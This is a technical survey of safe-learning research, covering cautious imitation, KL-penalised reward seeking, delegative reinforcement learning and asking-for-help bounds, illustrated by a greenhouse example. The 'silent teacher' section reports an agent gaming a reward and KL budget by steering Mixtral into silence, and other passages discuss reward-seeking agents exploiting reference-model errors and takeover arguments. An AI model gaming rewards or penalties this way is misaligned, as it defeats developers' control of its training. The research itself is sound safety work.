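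In the watering example, if A is right, the gardener waits with probability 0.3. When the machine is in charge, the probability of waiting is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.39, which is 1.3 times as high. These factors multiply over time. If θ stayed at 0.3 for ten evenings, ten waits in a row could be almost 14 times as likely with the machine in charge as with the gardener. But as queries become rarer, each new factor gets closer to 1.

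Cohen and colleagues derive a bound for any event B that is defined on the first t steps. Let p now be the probability of B if the mentor chose every action, and let z = (t²s/27p)^(1/3). The probability that B happens under the imitator, while the true model stays in the credible set, is at most

t²s / (27 × (ln z − ln ln(1 + z))³).

This limit falls to 0 as p does, so an event that is unlikely enough under the mentor is also unlikely under the imitator. The proof doesn't depend on what B is, so designers don't have to list disasters, score them or recognise them in advance. The mentor's own behaviour determines which events are rare. If she almost never lets the plants freeze, the bound covers frozen plants. It would also cover a danger she avoids out of habit and couldn't name.

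Earlier bounds for imitation limited the expected loss, where the loss function had a fixed maximum. Under such bounds, a rise in probability from 1% to 2% counts about as much as a rise from a billionth to 1%. Cohen and colleagues consider the second rise far more worrying, because people generally keep devastating events very improbable. Their bound is therefore strictest for the events that are least likely when the mentor acts.

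The bound also covers more events than Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem, which stops applying once an event has happened and exempts whatever the mentor does. For the imitator, B can be the second fire or the tenth. The bound doesn't depend on who acted last, so B can also be a disaster that the gardener completes because the machine's earlier choices left her no safe action.

However, the bound falls very slowly as p shrinks, because it depends on the logarithm of p. With the same s as before and t = 1,000, it is below 1 only if p is below about e^(−17,000,000). Since θ is at most 1, multiplying the factors gives a better limit over so short a period, but that limit is still 2^1000 times p. The result is much stronger for actions the mentor would never take. If she gives an action probability exactly 0, the lowest credible probability is also 0, whatever the constants.

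The bound also assumes fairness, meaning that neither the environment nor the mentor responds to who chose the earlier actions. A gardener who becomes careless because the machine has been doing most of the work would violate this assumption. The imitator also requires realizability for the mentor's policy, though not for the environment. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often infeasible, because any computational model of a person will differ from the person. They have no general method for estimating w, which designers need to choose α.

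### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a small simulation of an expensive travel agency. The mentor recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by choosing four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the mentor chooses "yes" with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. These twelve probabilities allow 3^12, or 531,441, possible mentor models.

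A client quits when some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times as well as the right set. Recommending a single restaurant without a star therefore loses a client who always wants a starred restaurant. The mentor rarely loses a client.

With α = 10^-14, the imitator made an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 queries over 32,768 (2^15) steps across 20 random seeds. Most steps involve no client, so it queried the mentor on roughly 4% of the recommendations. No client quit in any run.

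Such a small α makes the imitator very cautious. At step 1,000 of one run, the true probability that the mentor would choose a particular combination for the second client was 22%. The credible models' estimates ranged from 11% to 44%, and the imitator used the lowest. That estimate came from a model about four million times less probable than the true one.

The imitator asked far less often than the theory requires. For these settings, s is about 2 × 10^50, so it places no limit on a run of 32,768 steps. The simulation was also an easy test, because the true mentor model was in the class and the next client didn't depend on earlier recommendations. Twenty runs without a loss are compatible with a failure rate as high as one run in seven.

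### Seeking reward close to a prediction of the mentor

Developers usually want a system to do more than imitate, so they often let it seek reward but penalise it for departing from a reference policy, such as a model trained to imitate people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that without this penalty the system may exploit errors in the learned reward. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the system's probability to the reference's for each action the system takes. If the system always takes an action that the reference would take 1% of the time, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

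The problem is that the reference only predicts what the trusted person will do. Training makes it give high probability to what she does, but doesn't make it rule out everything she would never do. Suppose the gardener never leaves the fuel valve open, but the reference gives this a probability of 0.5%. A machine that leaves it open 0.5% of the time gets no penalty for diverging from the reference, although its divergence from the gardener herself is infinite.

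A machine that seeks reward can exploit such errors deliberately. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show that the altered copies of the person let the machine switch to pursuing reward after an unprecedented event, with little total divergence from the reference. By their theorem, the resulting policy can have nearly the highest possible value, and the limit on its divergence depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the reward function, the event and the target value.

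More data about the person helps surprisingly little, because simple events keep happening for the first time. Measuring distance with total variation instead can be worse, because the only actions that become more probable are those that maximise reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the person.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can also fail when errors in the learned reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not rare enough. Some policies can then earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty works better.

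Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were trained with such a penalty, but this can no longer be assumed. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason at length, omits the penalty because these models need to move far from their starting point, and it uses a simple rule to check answers and assign rewards. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model in training, so the reference also moves away from the original model.

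### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for this failure in Mixtral, a language model then close to the state of the art. Their agent played a teacher talking to a student, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. The agent earned more reward when a second program rated the student's reply as more positive. Mixtral also served as the reference policy.

The researchers couldn't find a constant penalty that worked, because the agent either ignored it after finding a high-reward strategy or never learned. So they gave the agent a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (fragments of text).

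The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and once both sides had been silent for a few turns, Mixtral predicted more silence. The agent therefore used most of its budget at the start and needed very little to stay silent after that. With a budget of 20 nats, it also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more rewards into the conversation.

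A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the reference would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student's worries with silence. They infer that the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral's prediction of them. When they made the conversations longer without raising the total budget, silence was as common as before with 10 nats and more common with 20.

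GPT-3.5, as the judge, rated Mixtral's own teacher above the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent in 89%. The experiment shows that a reward-seeking agent can push an imitative model into simple behaviour that people would rarely exhibit. It doesn't show the catastrophic version, in which the agent waits for a new event and then pursues reward by any means. Silence is also simple for reasons unrelated to reward, so the result doesn't test the claim that nearly optimal policies are simple.

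### Replacing the average with the minimum

Cohen and colleagues propose the cautious imitator as the reference. An ordinary Bayesian reference averages over its models, so a strange model with a weight of one in a thousand can add a thousandth to the probability of a strange action. The imitator uses the lowest probability that any credible model gives the action, so an extra model can never raise it. If the true mentor model is in the credible set and gives an action a probability of 0, the imitator also gives it 0, however many altered copies of the mentor model are in the set.

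Any policy within a given budget of the imitator is therefore also within that budget of the mentor. If the mentor takes an action with probability 0.3 and the imitator assigns it 0.1, an agent that always takes the action uses 2.3 nats of the budget instead of 1.2, so the underestimate makes the agent more cautious. The new principle is summarised as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

In an unfamiliar situation, every action may have a very low credible probability, and then no policy fits the budget. The agent must therefore be able to decline to act, and ideally to ask the mentor. Cohen and colleagues find the bound on the imitator's queries encouraging here, but that theorem covers an imitating agent, and a reward-seeking agent may keep steering towards situations where the models disagree.

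They could not test the proposal because nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently over a rich class. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a practical relative of the minimum rule for a fixed number of models. The method draws an output from the average of the models and accepts it with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all their probabilities for it. After R rejections, the method abstains.

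With s = 1 and R = 1, this is the imitator's rule. In the watering example, allowing a second draw would reduce the chance of abstaining from 30% to 9%. But it would also raise the unaided chance of waiting from 30% to 39%, which is higher than the true figure if A is right.

### The mentor's ability as a ceiling

A perfect imitator is only as good as its mentor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls this the basic problem with imitation learning, because there is no reason to expect pure imitation to generalise beyond the ability of the people it copies. If the gardener has never worked out how to save blighted plants, its imitator won't save them either.

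Models trained on many people can do somewhat better. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records of chess games, and it sometimes outperformed every player in the data. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on statements by simulated experts about fictional people and places. When 100 experts each knew a fifth of the facts and made different errors, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly.

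It did so by always giving the most probable answer, which amounted to a vote among the experts. When it sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, as a faithful imitator does, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. Always taking the most probable action would also undermine the bound on rare events. A gardener who waters on 70% of warm evenings has less than a 3% chance of watering on ten in a row, but a machine that always copies her most likely choice will water on all ten.

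Abreu and colleagues also found that a model can surpass each expert if the experts mostly write about what they know. This is compatible with the imitator's guarantees if the mentor is a team that gives each problem to its best-qualified member, because the machine could then outperform any one gardener without outperforming the team.

Reward-seeking agents don't have this ceiling. Ebtekar and Cohen contrast their agent with imitative methods because it maximises expected value at almost all times and can outperform its mentors. A reward-seeking agent that stays close to the cautious imitator would fall between the two. Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman performance" from it, but acknowledge that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

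Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that resembling people also makes imitators safe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did would be easy to tell from a human, which would make it a very poor imitator. They think regulators could treat imitators more leniently than agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible. The argument is weaker for an imitator that acquires powers no person has had, because its data can't show what people would do with them.

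In an online discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one reader objected that the plan works only until somebody wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that anyone who can extend past rewards to a new situation can probably extend normal behaviour to it too. The first reader disagreed, saying that people can recognise a cured disease or a won chess game even if they would never have thought of the steps that led there. For a task like that, a reward may guide the agent better than the mentor's behaviour, but it also leaves the agent free to take steps the mentor would have had good reason to avoid.

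## Guarantees over a finite time in environments with traps

The bounds for the pessimistic agent and for Golden Handcuffs leave out whatever the agent has already lost to a trap. A stricter comparison starts the agent and its mentor together at the first step. If the greenhouse machine freezes the plants on day 3, every later harvest the gardener would have had counts as part of the machine's loss. Kosoy proved a regret bound of this kind in 2019 for environments with finitely many states, and Plaut and colleagues have since proved one for infinitely many.

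### Delegating actions that may not be safe

Kosoy calls her setting delegative reinforcement learning and the mentor an advisor. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, and the agent knows the reward for each state. The agent starts with N hypotheses of equal weight, each pairing a world model with a mentor model. On each step it either acts itself or delegates to the mentor. If it delegates, it sees which action the mentor took and which state followed.

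In every hypothesis, the mentor must meet two conditions:

- She never takes an action that reduces the value obtainable in the long run.
- In every state, she has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

The first condition rules out permanent losses but not wasted time. If no action does lasting harm, a mentor who picks at random from m actions meets both conditions for any ε below 1/m. An agent that always delegated to her would avoid traps but still perform badly, so the agent has to learn to do better than her.

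The algorithm is a version of Thompson sampling:

1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to the weights and adopts the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it delegates if any remaining hypothesis gives the mentor zero probability of taking that action in the current state.
3. After each step, it updates the weights, using the mentor's choice as evidence if it delegated.
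4. It discards every hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, it spends the rest of the interval taking actions that the mentor might take under every remaining hypothesis. It delegates to the mentor when there is no such action.

The second condition on the mentor lets the machine eventually stop asking about a vent the gardener never opens, whereas under simple elimination it would ask forever. Suppose the machine has two hypotheses about freezing nights. In one, opening the vent is best, and the gardener opens it on 10% of such nights. In the other, opening it kills the plants, so she never does. If she opens it once, she refutes the second hypothesis. Each time she keeps it shut, the odds of the first hypothesis fall by a tenth. With η = 0.001, the machine discards the first hypothesis after 66 delegations in which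 the vent stays shut, and then stops asking.

Kosoy's proof generalises this example. When the agent delegates because the hypotheses disagree about an action, the mentor's probability of taking it is above ε under hypotheses with a weight of at least η, and zero under others with a weight of at least η. The information from her choice is therefore at least on the order of ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most on the order of ln N/(ηε). With three hypotheses, η = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, that is about 11,000, ignoring a constant factor.

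Lowering η makes the agent less likely to discard the true hypothesis, but it also makes the agent ask the mentor more often. The probability of discarding the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), or 0.2% in this example. As long as that hypothesis remains, the agent never enters a trap, because it takes only actions that the true mentor might take.

### The regret bound and the number of hypotheses

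The value lost comes from four places: discarding the true hypothesis, changing plans between intervals, following a wrong hypothesis until the evidence exposes it, and delegating. Kosoy chooses η and the interval length to balance these losses. For γ close enough to 1, and whichever hypothesis is true, the agent's regret is then less than

C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + m) × (τ + 1)]^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4).

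Regret here is the value lost relative to the best possible policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. C is a constant, m is the number of actions, and τ reflects how much a recoverable mistake can reduce value, averaged over the hypotheses.

The agent's horizon, the number of steps that matter to it, is roughly 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. As the horizon grows, the agent's regret falls in inverse proportion to the horizon's fourth root. Total lost reward and the number of delegations both grow sublinearly, as the horizon to the powers 3/4 and 1/4 respectively. The designers have to set η and the interval length in advance for one value of γ, so a machine tuned for a horizon of one season would need new settings for a horizon of a decade.

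For a fixed horizon, the bound grows slightly faster than N^1.5. With three hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and τ = 9, and assuming C = 1, the bound drops below 1, and so becomes informative, only when the horizon exceeds about 96,000 steps. With six hypotheses, the horizon has to exceed ten million steps.

Kosoy's regret bound has no factor for the number of states, although *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, describes it as linear in that number. Kosoy leaves bounds in terms of states and actions to future work. The number of states matters indirectly, because more states usually allow more hypotheses about how the environment works. With ten states and two actions, there are 20 state-action pairs. If each pair has two possible results, there are 2^20 hypotheses, or about a million, and the horizon has to exceed 10^36 steps.

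Kosoy tried to replace the count of hypotheses with finer measures, such as the entropy of the prior, which is low when a few hypotheses have most of the probability. *Entropic Regret I*, the first essay in the series, proves a bound only for deterministic environments without traps.

### Where delegation can't help

Without the restriction to finitely many states, a machine can delegate every day and still fail to learn the right action before it is too late. Suppose the greenhouse machine chooses between two fertilisers every day and also decides when to harvest. Its reward comes at harvest and is proportional to the share of days on which the right fertiliser was used. One wrong day barely reduces the reward, so a gardener who tosses a coin each morning and harvests at the right time does no lasting harm on any single day, and often makes the best choice. But neither her actions nor anything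 else the machine observes before the harvest reveals which fertiliser is right, and after the harvest the machine can no longer use that information. This example needs an environment that keeps count of an unlimited number of days, which a fixed finite set of states can't do.

Kosoy's earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, extends the method to corrupt states, in which neither the reward nor the mentor's advice is reliable. Under suitable assumptions, the agent avoids these states. The post also covers countably infinite lists of hypotheses but gives no rate. Kosoy concedes that the conditions are unrealistic for people because they assume a mentor who can already avoid any catastrophe.

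*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* relaxes this. When a catastrophe is impending, the mentor's actions may lose some long-term value, and the regret bound depends on how fast that value is lost and how long the best policy needs to end the danger. MIRI, the research institute where Kosoy was an associate, says in its announcement *New paper* (2019) that an agent of this kind can mitigate catastrophes that its mentor couldn't mitigate alone. MIRI also acknowledges that the models still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions.

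### Judging safety by distance

A posterior over world models is useful only if the prior includes the true model and the agent can do the calculation. Plaut and colleagues use no world models in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their agent proposes an action, measures how far the present situation is from the nearest one in which the mentor showed it that action, and asks the mentor for help if the distance is too great.

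A situation x is a list of n numbers, such as the greenhouse's temperature, humidity and soil moisture. Let μ(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and let π(x) be the mentor's action there. The agent never observes μ, because experience shows only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Plaut and colleagues assume that there is a number L such that, for any two situations x and x′,

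|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. They call this local generalization. The left side compares two actions in the same situation x: what the mentor would do there, and what she did in x′. If the situations are close, copying her earlier action is almost as safe as asking her again.

Suppose temperature is the only feature and L is 0.01 per degree. The gardener kept the vent shut at −2 °C, and tonight it is −4 °C. Keeping it shut tonight can add at most 0.02 to the probability of catastrophe, compared with whatever she would do. The inequality doesn't guarantee that either action is safe. If she takes a large risk at −4 °C, an agent that copies her may take one too.

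How well the assumption fits depends on how the designers describe situations. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a description that recorded only size would place two very different cases close together, and a better description would separate them. Greenhouses have a similar jump at the freezing point. The agent needs accurate distances to the nearest earlier cases, though it doesn't need to know L or the full description. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

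An assumption of this kind is necessary. Without it, every departure from the mentor's choice could lead to certain catastrophe, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that this requirement is too strict even when the mentor's policy comes from a simple class.

### Why the mentor's policy must be learnable

Local generalization isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm whose number of queries is sublinear in the number of steps T, the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's approaches 1 in the worst case as T grows. The agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor was certain to avoid. This holds even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

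In the construction, each situation is a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout, while the other is safe at the edges and slightly risky in between, with the risk rising towards the middle as steeply as L allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the choice of safe action in one section doesn't restrict the choice in the next. A separate coin toss can therefore determine the safe action in each section, so a query in one section gives no information about the others.

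Suppose there are a million sections, L is 1, and the agent makes 10,000 queries in 100 million steps. At least 99% of the sections never receive a query, and the agent has to guess in those sections. It guesses wrong on about 50 million steps. Each wrong action adds a risk of one in four million on average, so the agent's chance of surviving them all is about four in a million.

The number of sections must lie between the number of queries and the number of steps. With too few sections, the agent could ask about each one. With as many sections as steps, each wrong action would carry so little risk that an agent could always choose wrongly and still have about a 78% chance of survival.

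The example is hard because the mentor's policy contains a million unrelated answers. Restricting the class of policies she might follow rules out such a policy. Plaut and colleagues measure a class by either its Littlestone dimension or its VC dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. The class "shut the vent below some temperature and open it above" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such policy opens the vent on the colder of two nights and shuts it on the warmer.

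A finite Littlestone dimension is enough by itself, but that threshold class doesn't have one if temperature varies continuously, because an adversary can keep choosing nights with temperatures closer and closer to the threshold. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are also "σ-smooth". This means that, whatever has happened so far, the next situation is at most 1/σ times as likely to fall in any region as it would be under some fixed baseline distribution.

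Smoothness is hard to satisfy in a physical system because each moment usually resembles the last. If the agent can always predict the next thermometer reading to within a range that has a baseline probability of 0.001, then σ is at most 0.001, and the factor of 1/σ in the bounds is at least 1,000.

### The algorithm

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner, which tries to predict the mentor's action, with the distance rule. Before it starts, the agent replaces the class of possible mentor policies with a finite list that approximates it and gives each policy on the list the same weight. At each step, it does the following:

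1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor what she would do, and reduces the weight of every policy that disagrees with her.
2. It picks a policy and looks up the action that the policy proposes. Policies with more weight are more likely to be picked, though if the agent has just asked, it picks one that fits her answer best.
3. It searches its stored examples for the nearest situation in which she took that same action.
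4. If that situation is further away than a set threshold, it asks her, follows her choice, and stores the situation and her action as a new example. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

Suppose the greenhouse machine proposes opening the vent at −3 °C. It has records of many nights near −3 °C when the gardener kept the vent shut, but she has never opened it below 8 °C. The nearest example of her opening it is 11 degrees away, so the machine asks her. It could have kept the vent shut without asking.

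The learner limits the number of mistakes, meaning steps on which the proposed action differs from the mentor's, and the distance rule limits how much risk each mistake adds. If the threshold is r, a mistaken action that the agent takes alone adds at most L × r to the risk. The total excess risk is therefore at most the number of mistakes times L × r. Eliminating hypotheses until they all agree allows no mistakes, whereas this agent can make many as long as each adds little enough risk.

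The number of queries is harder to bound because a query doesn't always mark off a region in which the agent never has to ask again. If the machine proposes opening the vent at −3 °C and the gardener shuts it, the new example helps only with shutting, so the machine may make the same proposal the next night and have to ask again. Every repeat of this kind is a mistake by the learner, so the limit on mistakes also limits these queries. When the gardener agrees with the proposal, the new example marks off a region for that action, and only a limited number of these regions fit into the space.

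This analysis needs no world model or observed rewards, and it holds for every μ that satisfies local generalization. However, the size of the finite list of policies is a serious computational obstacle. For one feature, a million steps and a VC dimension of 5, the paper's formula allows up to 10^28 policies, and the algorithm has to update their weights whenever the first rule makes it ask the mentor.

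### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still accomplish nothing, so Plaut, Zhu and Russell ended their first paper by asking whether an algorithm could also keep its loss of reward sublinear in an environment with irreversible changes and only one attempt. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, which Plaut and colleagues published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, gives such an algorithm. The environment may have infinitely many states, some of them impossible to leave, and the agent is never reset.

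The proof is a chain of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

**From constant feedback to occasional queries.** An ordinary online learner sees the correct answer after every step. In the first reduction, the agent asks the mentor on a random sample of about k of the T steps, and the learner sees the correct answer only on those steps. If the learner would make at most R mistakes over k steps with full feedback, its expected number of mistakes over all T steps is at most (T/k) × R. Error bounds for online learners typically grow like the square root of the number of steps, which is too fast for the rest of the proof. The paper therefore assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to the known class. If that class has Littlestone dimension d, R is at most d, however long the run.

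**From few mistakes to little harm.** The second reduction adds the distance rule. Plaut and colleagues set k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and the distance threshold to T^(−1/(n+1)), where n is the number of features. A longer run therefore has a stricter threshold from the first step. This lets the total excess risk, not just the average per step, shrink as T grows.

Suppose the greenhouse machine observes only temperature, on a scale from 0 to 1, with L = 0.1, d = 5 and a million steps. Then k is about 31,600 and the threshold is 0.001. The learner makes at most 158 mistakes on average, and each one that the machine acts on adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the total excess risk is at most about 1.6%. The machine asks on roughly 34,000 steps, ignoring constant factors, and nearly all of these are the random checks.

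**From little harm to high reward.** The third reduction uses the same algorithm. The agent never observes μ, so its behaviour doesn't depend on what μ represents, and the harm bound applies to every choice of μ. Plaut and colleagues let μ stand for the probability of moving into a chosen set of states, such as those in which the plants are alive. Local generalization must now hold for the transitions, so in the present state, the action the mentor would take in a nearby state must lead to almost the same distribution over next states as the action she would take in the present one.

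They then split the lost reward into two parts. The first comes from reaching worse states than the mentor would have reached, judged by what she would earn there. The second comes from taking worse actions in the states the agent reaches. If the total excess risk is at most R(T), the first part is at most T × R(T), since at each step the agent's disadvantage in reaching good states is at most R(T) and the reward is at most 1. The second part is at most R(T) if rewards also satisfy local generalization. Without that assumption, it is at most the number of mistakes.

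In the example, the machine therefore loses at most 158 + 1,000,000 × 0.0158, or about 16,000, out of a possible million. The total risk has to vanish as the run gets longer. If a 10% excess chance of killing the plants remained, the machine could lose a tenth of the reward on every later day, and its regret would be linear.

The final theorem gives the same main exponent for both quantities. If the class has a finite VC dimension d and the states are σ-smooth:

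- Regret is of order L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ).
- The number of queries is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + D^n), where D is the largest distance between any two states that the agent visits and D^n is averaged over runs.

With a finite Littlestone dimension, the 1/σ terms disappear.

Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible performance even if its mentor seldom does well, but the mentor must never enter a trap. Plaut and colleagues' theorem places no condition on the mentor's skill or safety, but it guarantees only that the agent will match her. If the gardener has a 30% chance of killing the plants, the theorem allows the machine nearly the same chance.

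### The effect of dimension

The exponent (2n + 1)/(2n + 2) is below 1 for every n, so the agent always becomes self-sufficient in the limit, but how soon depends heavily on n. The share of steps on which the agent asks is T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) divided by T, or T^(−1/(2n+2)). In the 2026 paper, the total excess risk has the same order, apart from a logarithmic factor. The figures below are calculated from this formula, leaving out constants and other factors.

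| Number of features n | Order of queries | Share of steps when T = 10^6 | Steps needed for a share of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 3% | 10^8 |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 10% | 10^12 |
| 5 | T^(11/12) | 32% | 10^24 |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 53% | 10^44 |

The greenhouse machine would ask for help on about 31,600 of its first million steps with only a thermometer, and on about 534,000 with ten sensors. At one step per second, the ten-sensor machine would have to run for far longer than the age of the universe before the share of steps on which it asks fell to 1%. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" for large n.

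A fixed number of examples covers less of the space as features are added. On a line of length 1, ten evenly spaced examples leave no point more than 0.05 from the nearest one. A grid with the same spacing takes 100 examples in a square and ten billion in ten dimensions, and the corners of each cell are still more than 0.05 from the nearest example.

The factor D^n raises the limit further. If each of ten readings runs from 0 to 1, the largest possible distance is √10, and its tenth power is 100,000. With the paper's threshold, the limit on queries for covering the space is in the tens of billions for a run of a million steps, so the theorem doesn't rule out asking at every step. These are worst-case limits, and a real greenhouse would probably need fewer queries, because its readings move together and most combinations never occur.

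With one feature and a million steps, the first paper's algorithm makes a number of queries of order T^(5/6), or 10% of steps, and has an excess risk of order T^(−1/3), or 1%. The later version queries on 3% of steps and has an excess risk of order 3%. The reduction in queries therefore comes partly from accepting more risk, and designers could choose a different balance by changing k and the threshold.

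Traps don't cause this dependence on dimension. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for infinite environments in which an agent can recover from every error. Liaw and Plaut, whose agent has no mentor and can only abstain or commit, also have a regret bound that worsens exponentially with dimension. Their agent experiments only within a trusted region around familiar inputs and stops committing wherever the evidence already shows harm. The trusted region is wider for longer runs. Kosoy's agent avoids this dependence because it has finitely many states and doesn't need to measure how similar they are. But an agent with finitely many states can eventually ask about every one, which an agent in the real world can't do.

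The mentor's workload is partly due to the agent starting with no data. The agent in the 2026 paper learns only from its own queries, so the mentor has to supply every example while the agent is running. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving it an initial set of recorded decisions, which could significantly improve the bounds. For example, a gardener's ten-year log would already cover many of the conditions that an agent running her greenhouse is likely to meet.

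## Whether the bounds hold for hypothesis classes rich enough for real planning

In most of the examples so far, the greenhouse machine had two or three world models, each with a sizeable weight. An agent planning in the real world needs a class rich enough to include an accurate model of that world, and such a class also includes an enormous number of wrong ones. The prior weights of all these models must sum to 1, and several of the bounds depend heavily on how much weight the accurate model gets.

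### The weight of a 1,000-bit world

A prior over programs usually gives a program of k bits a weight of about 2^−k. A thousand bits, or 125 characters of ordinary text, is very little for describing a greenhouse, its weather and its gardener, but a true model of even that length has a weight of only 2^−1000, or about 10^−301.

Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem says that the chance that the agent is the first to cause an event E is at most (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)). Suppose w(μ) is 2^−1000 and E's rival takes 20 more bits to describe than the true model, so c_E is 2^−20. If the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, 1 − β can be at most 0.01 × 2^−1020, or about 10^−309, so β begins with 309 nines. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits and would round β to 1. The agent would then have no credible set, because the set must weigh more than β and no set of models can weigh more than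 1.

The table below applies each agent's formula to the same weight, using the settings from earlier examples. For the imitator, this is the weight on the true mentor model, and α is a hundredth of that weight. Kosoy's agent has 2^1000 equally weighted hypotheses.

| Agent | What the formula gives |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | 1 − β of at most about 10^−309 |
| Cautious imitator | a limit of about 10^1212 on the sum of θ³ |
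| Kosoy's agent | a horizon of over 10^1800 steps before the regret bound is informative |
| Golden Handcuffs agent | at most about 7 × 10^10 queries from the safety trigger |

The last figure is so much smaller because it depends on the logarithm of the weight, and ln(2^1000) is only 693.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and Cohen and colleagues see no clear criterion for choosing one. Designers could pick a language in which the true world has a short description, but only if they already knew a lot about that world.

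### What data can and can't remove

An initial period under the mentor's control can raise this small weight. If each observation halves the weight of the wrong models relative to the true one, a thousand observations raise the true model's weight from 2^−1000 to one half. A 1 − β of about 5 × 10^−9 is then enough.

This works because most wrong models make wrong predictions about events that happen regardless of what the agent does. A model that predicts warmer nights than days fails almost at once. If a model gives each thermometer reading half the probability that the true model does, its weight relative to the true model falls by a factor of about a thousand every ten readings.

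Model C predicts ruin only if the vent opens on a freezing night, so it loses nothing in this way and stays in the credible set until the gardener opens the vent. The machine's caution saves the plants if C is right, but keeps a useful vent closed if A is right.

The theorem's dependence on w(μ) also comes partly from its proof, which tracks only the true model's rival. Ebtekar and Cohen's proof for Golden Handcuffs instead adds up the weight of all the models' rivals. They don't apply this method to the pessimistic agent, but it works there too. Suppose that every model has a rival for E with at least a fraction c_E of that model's weight, as it does if turning any program into its rival takes the same 20 extra bits. Until E happens, the rivals together hold at least c_E of the total weight. The models outside the credible set hold less than 1 − β. If 1 − β is no larger than c_E, at least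 one rival must be in the set, which is enough to stop the agent from causing E.

If a rival world model takes 20 more bits to describe than the true one, 1 − β can then be about one in a million, however many bits the true one takes. But the required value still depends on the complexity of the disaster. If recognising the disaster takes 1,000 bits, 1 − β has to be below 2^−1000, and the Golden Handcuffs agent needs an L above 2^1000.

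### A bad ending for every action

In a class this rich, some models predict harm even from familiar actions. The gardener may have kept the vent shut on a thousand freezing nights, but some model fits all those nights and predicts that keeping it shut tonight will kill the plants. In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen acknowledges that an agent can't act if there is a plausible account of how each action will end badly.

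Model C alone doesn't paralyse the pessimistic agent. The agent is certain to ask the mentor only when every option has a worst case of 0. Most of the models that cause this are like the earlier rival for the millionth step, in that they predict all rewards will stop at some step n, whatever the agent does.

Ebtekar and Cohen write the number n in about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂(n + 1) bits. Suppose a model needs ten more bits to say that the rewards stop at step n. For a 1,000-bit world, the precedent theorem requires a 1 − β of 10^−309. At least one such model is then in the credible set at every step up to about step 10^300, so the machine would ask the gardener every time until then. With a 1 − β of 2^−20, these models are sure to force queries only for the first few dozen steps. Protecting against a disaster that takes 30 more bits to describe raises that to about 1.2 billion steps. A larger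 L places the same burden on the mentors of the Golden Handcuffs agent.

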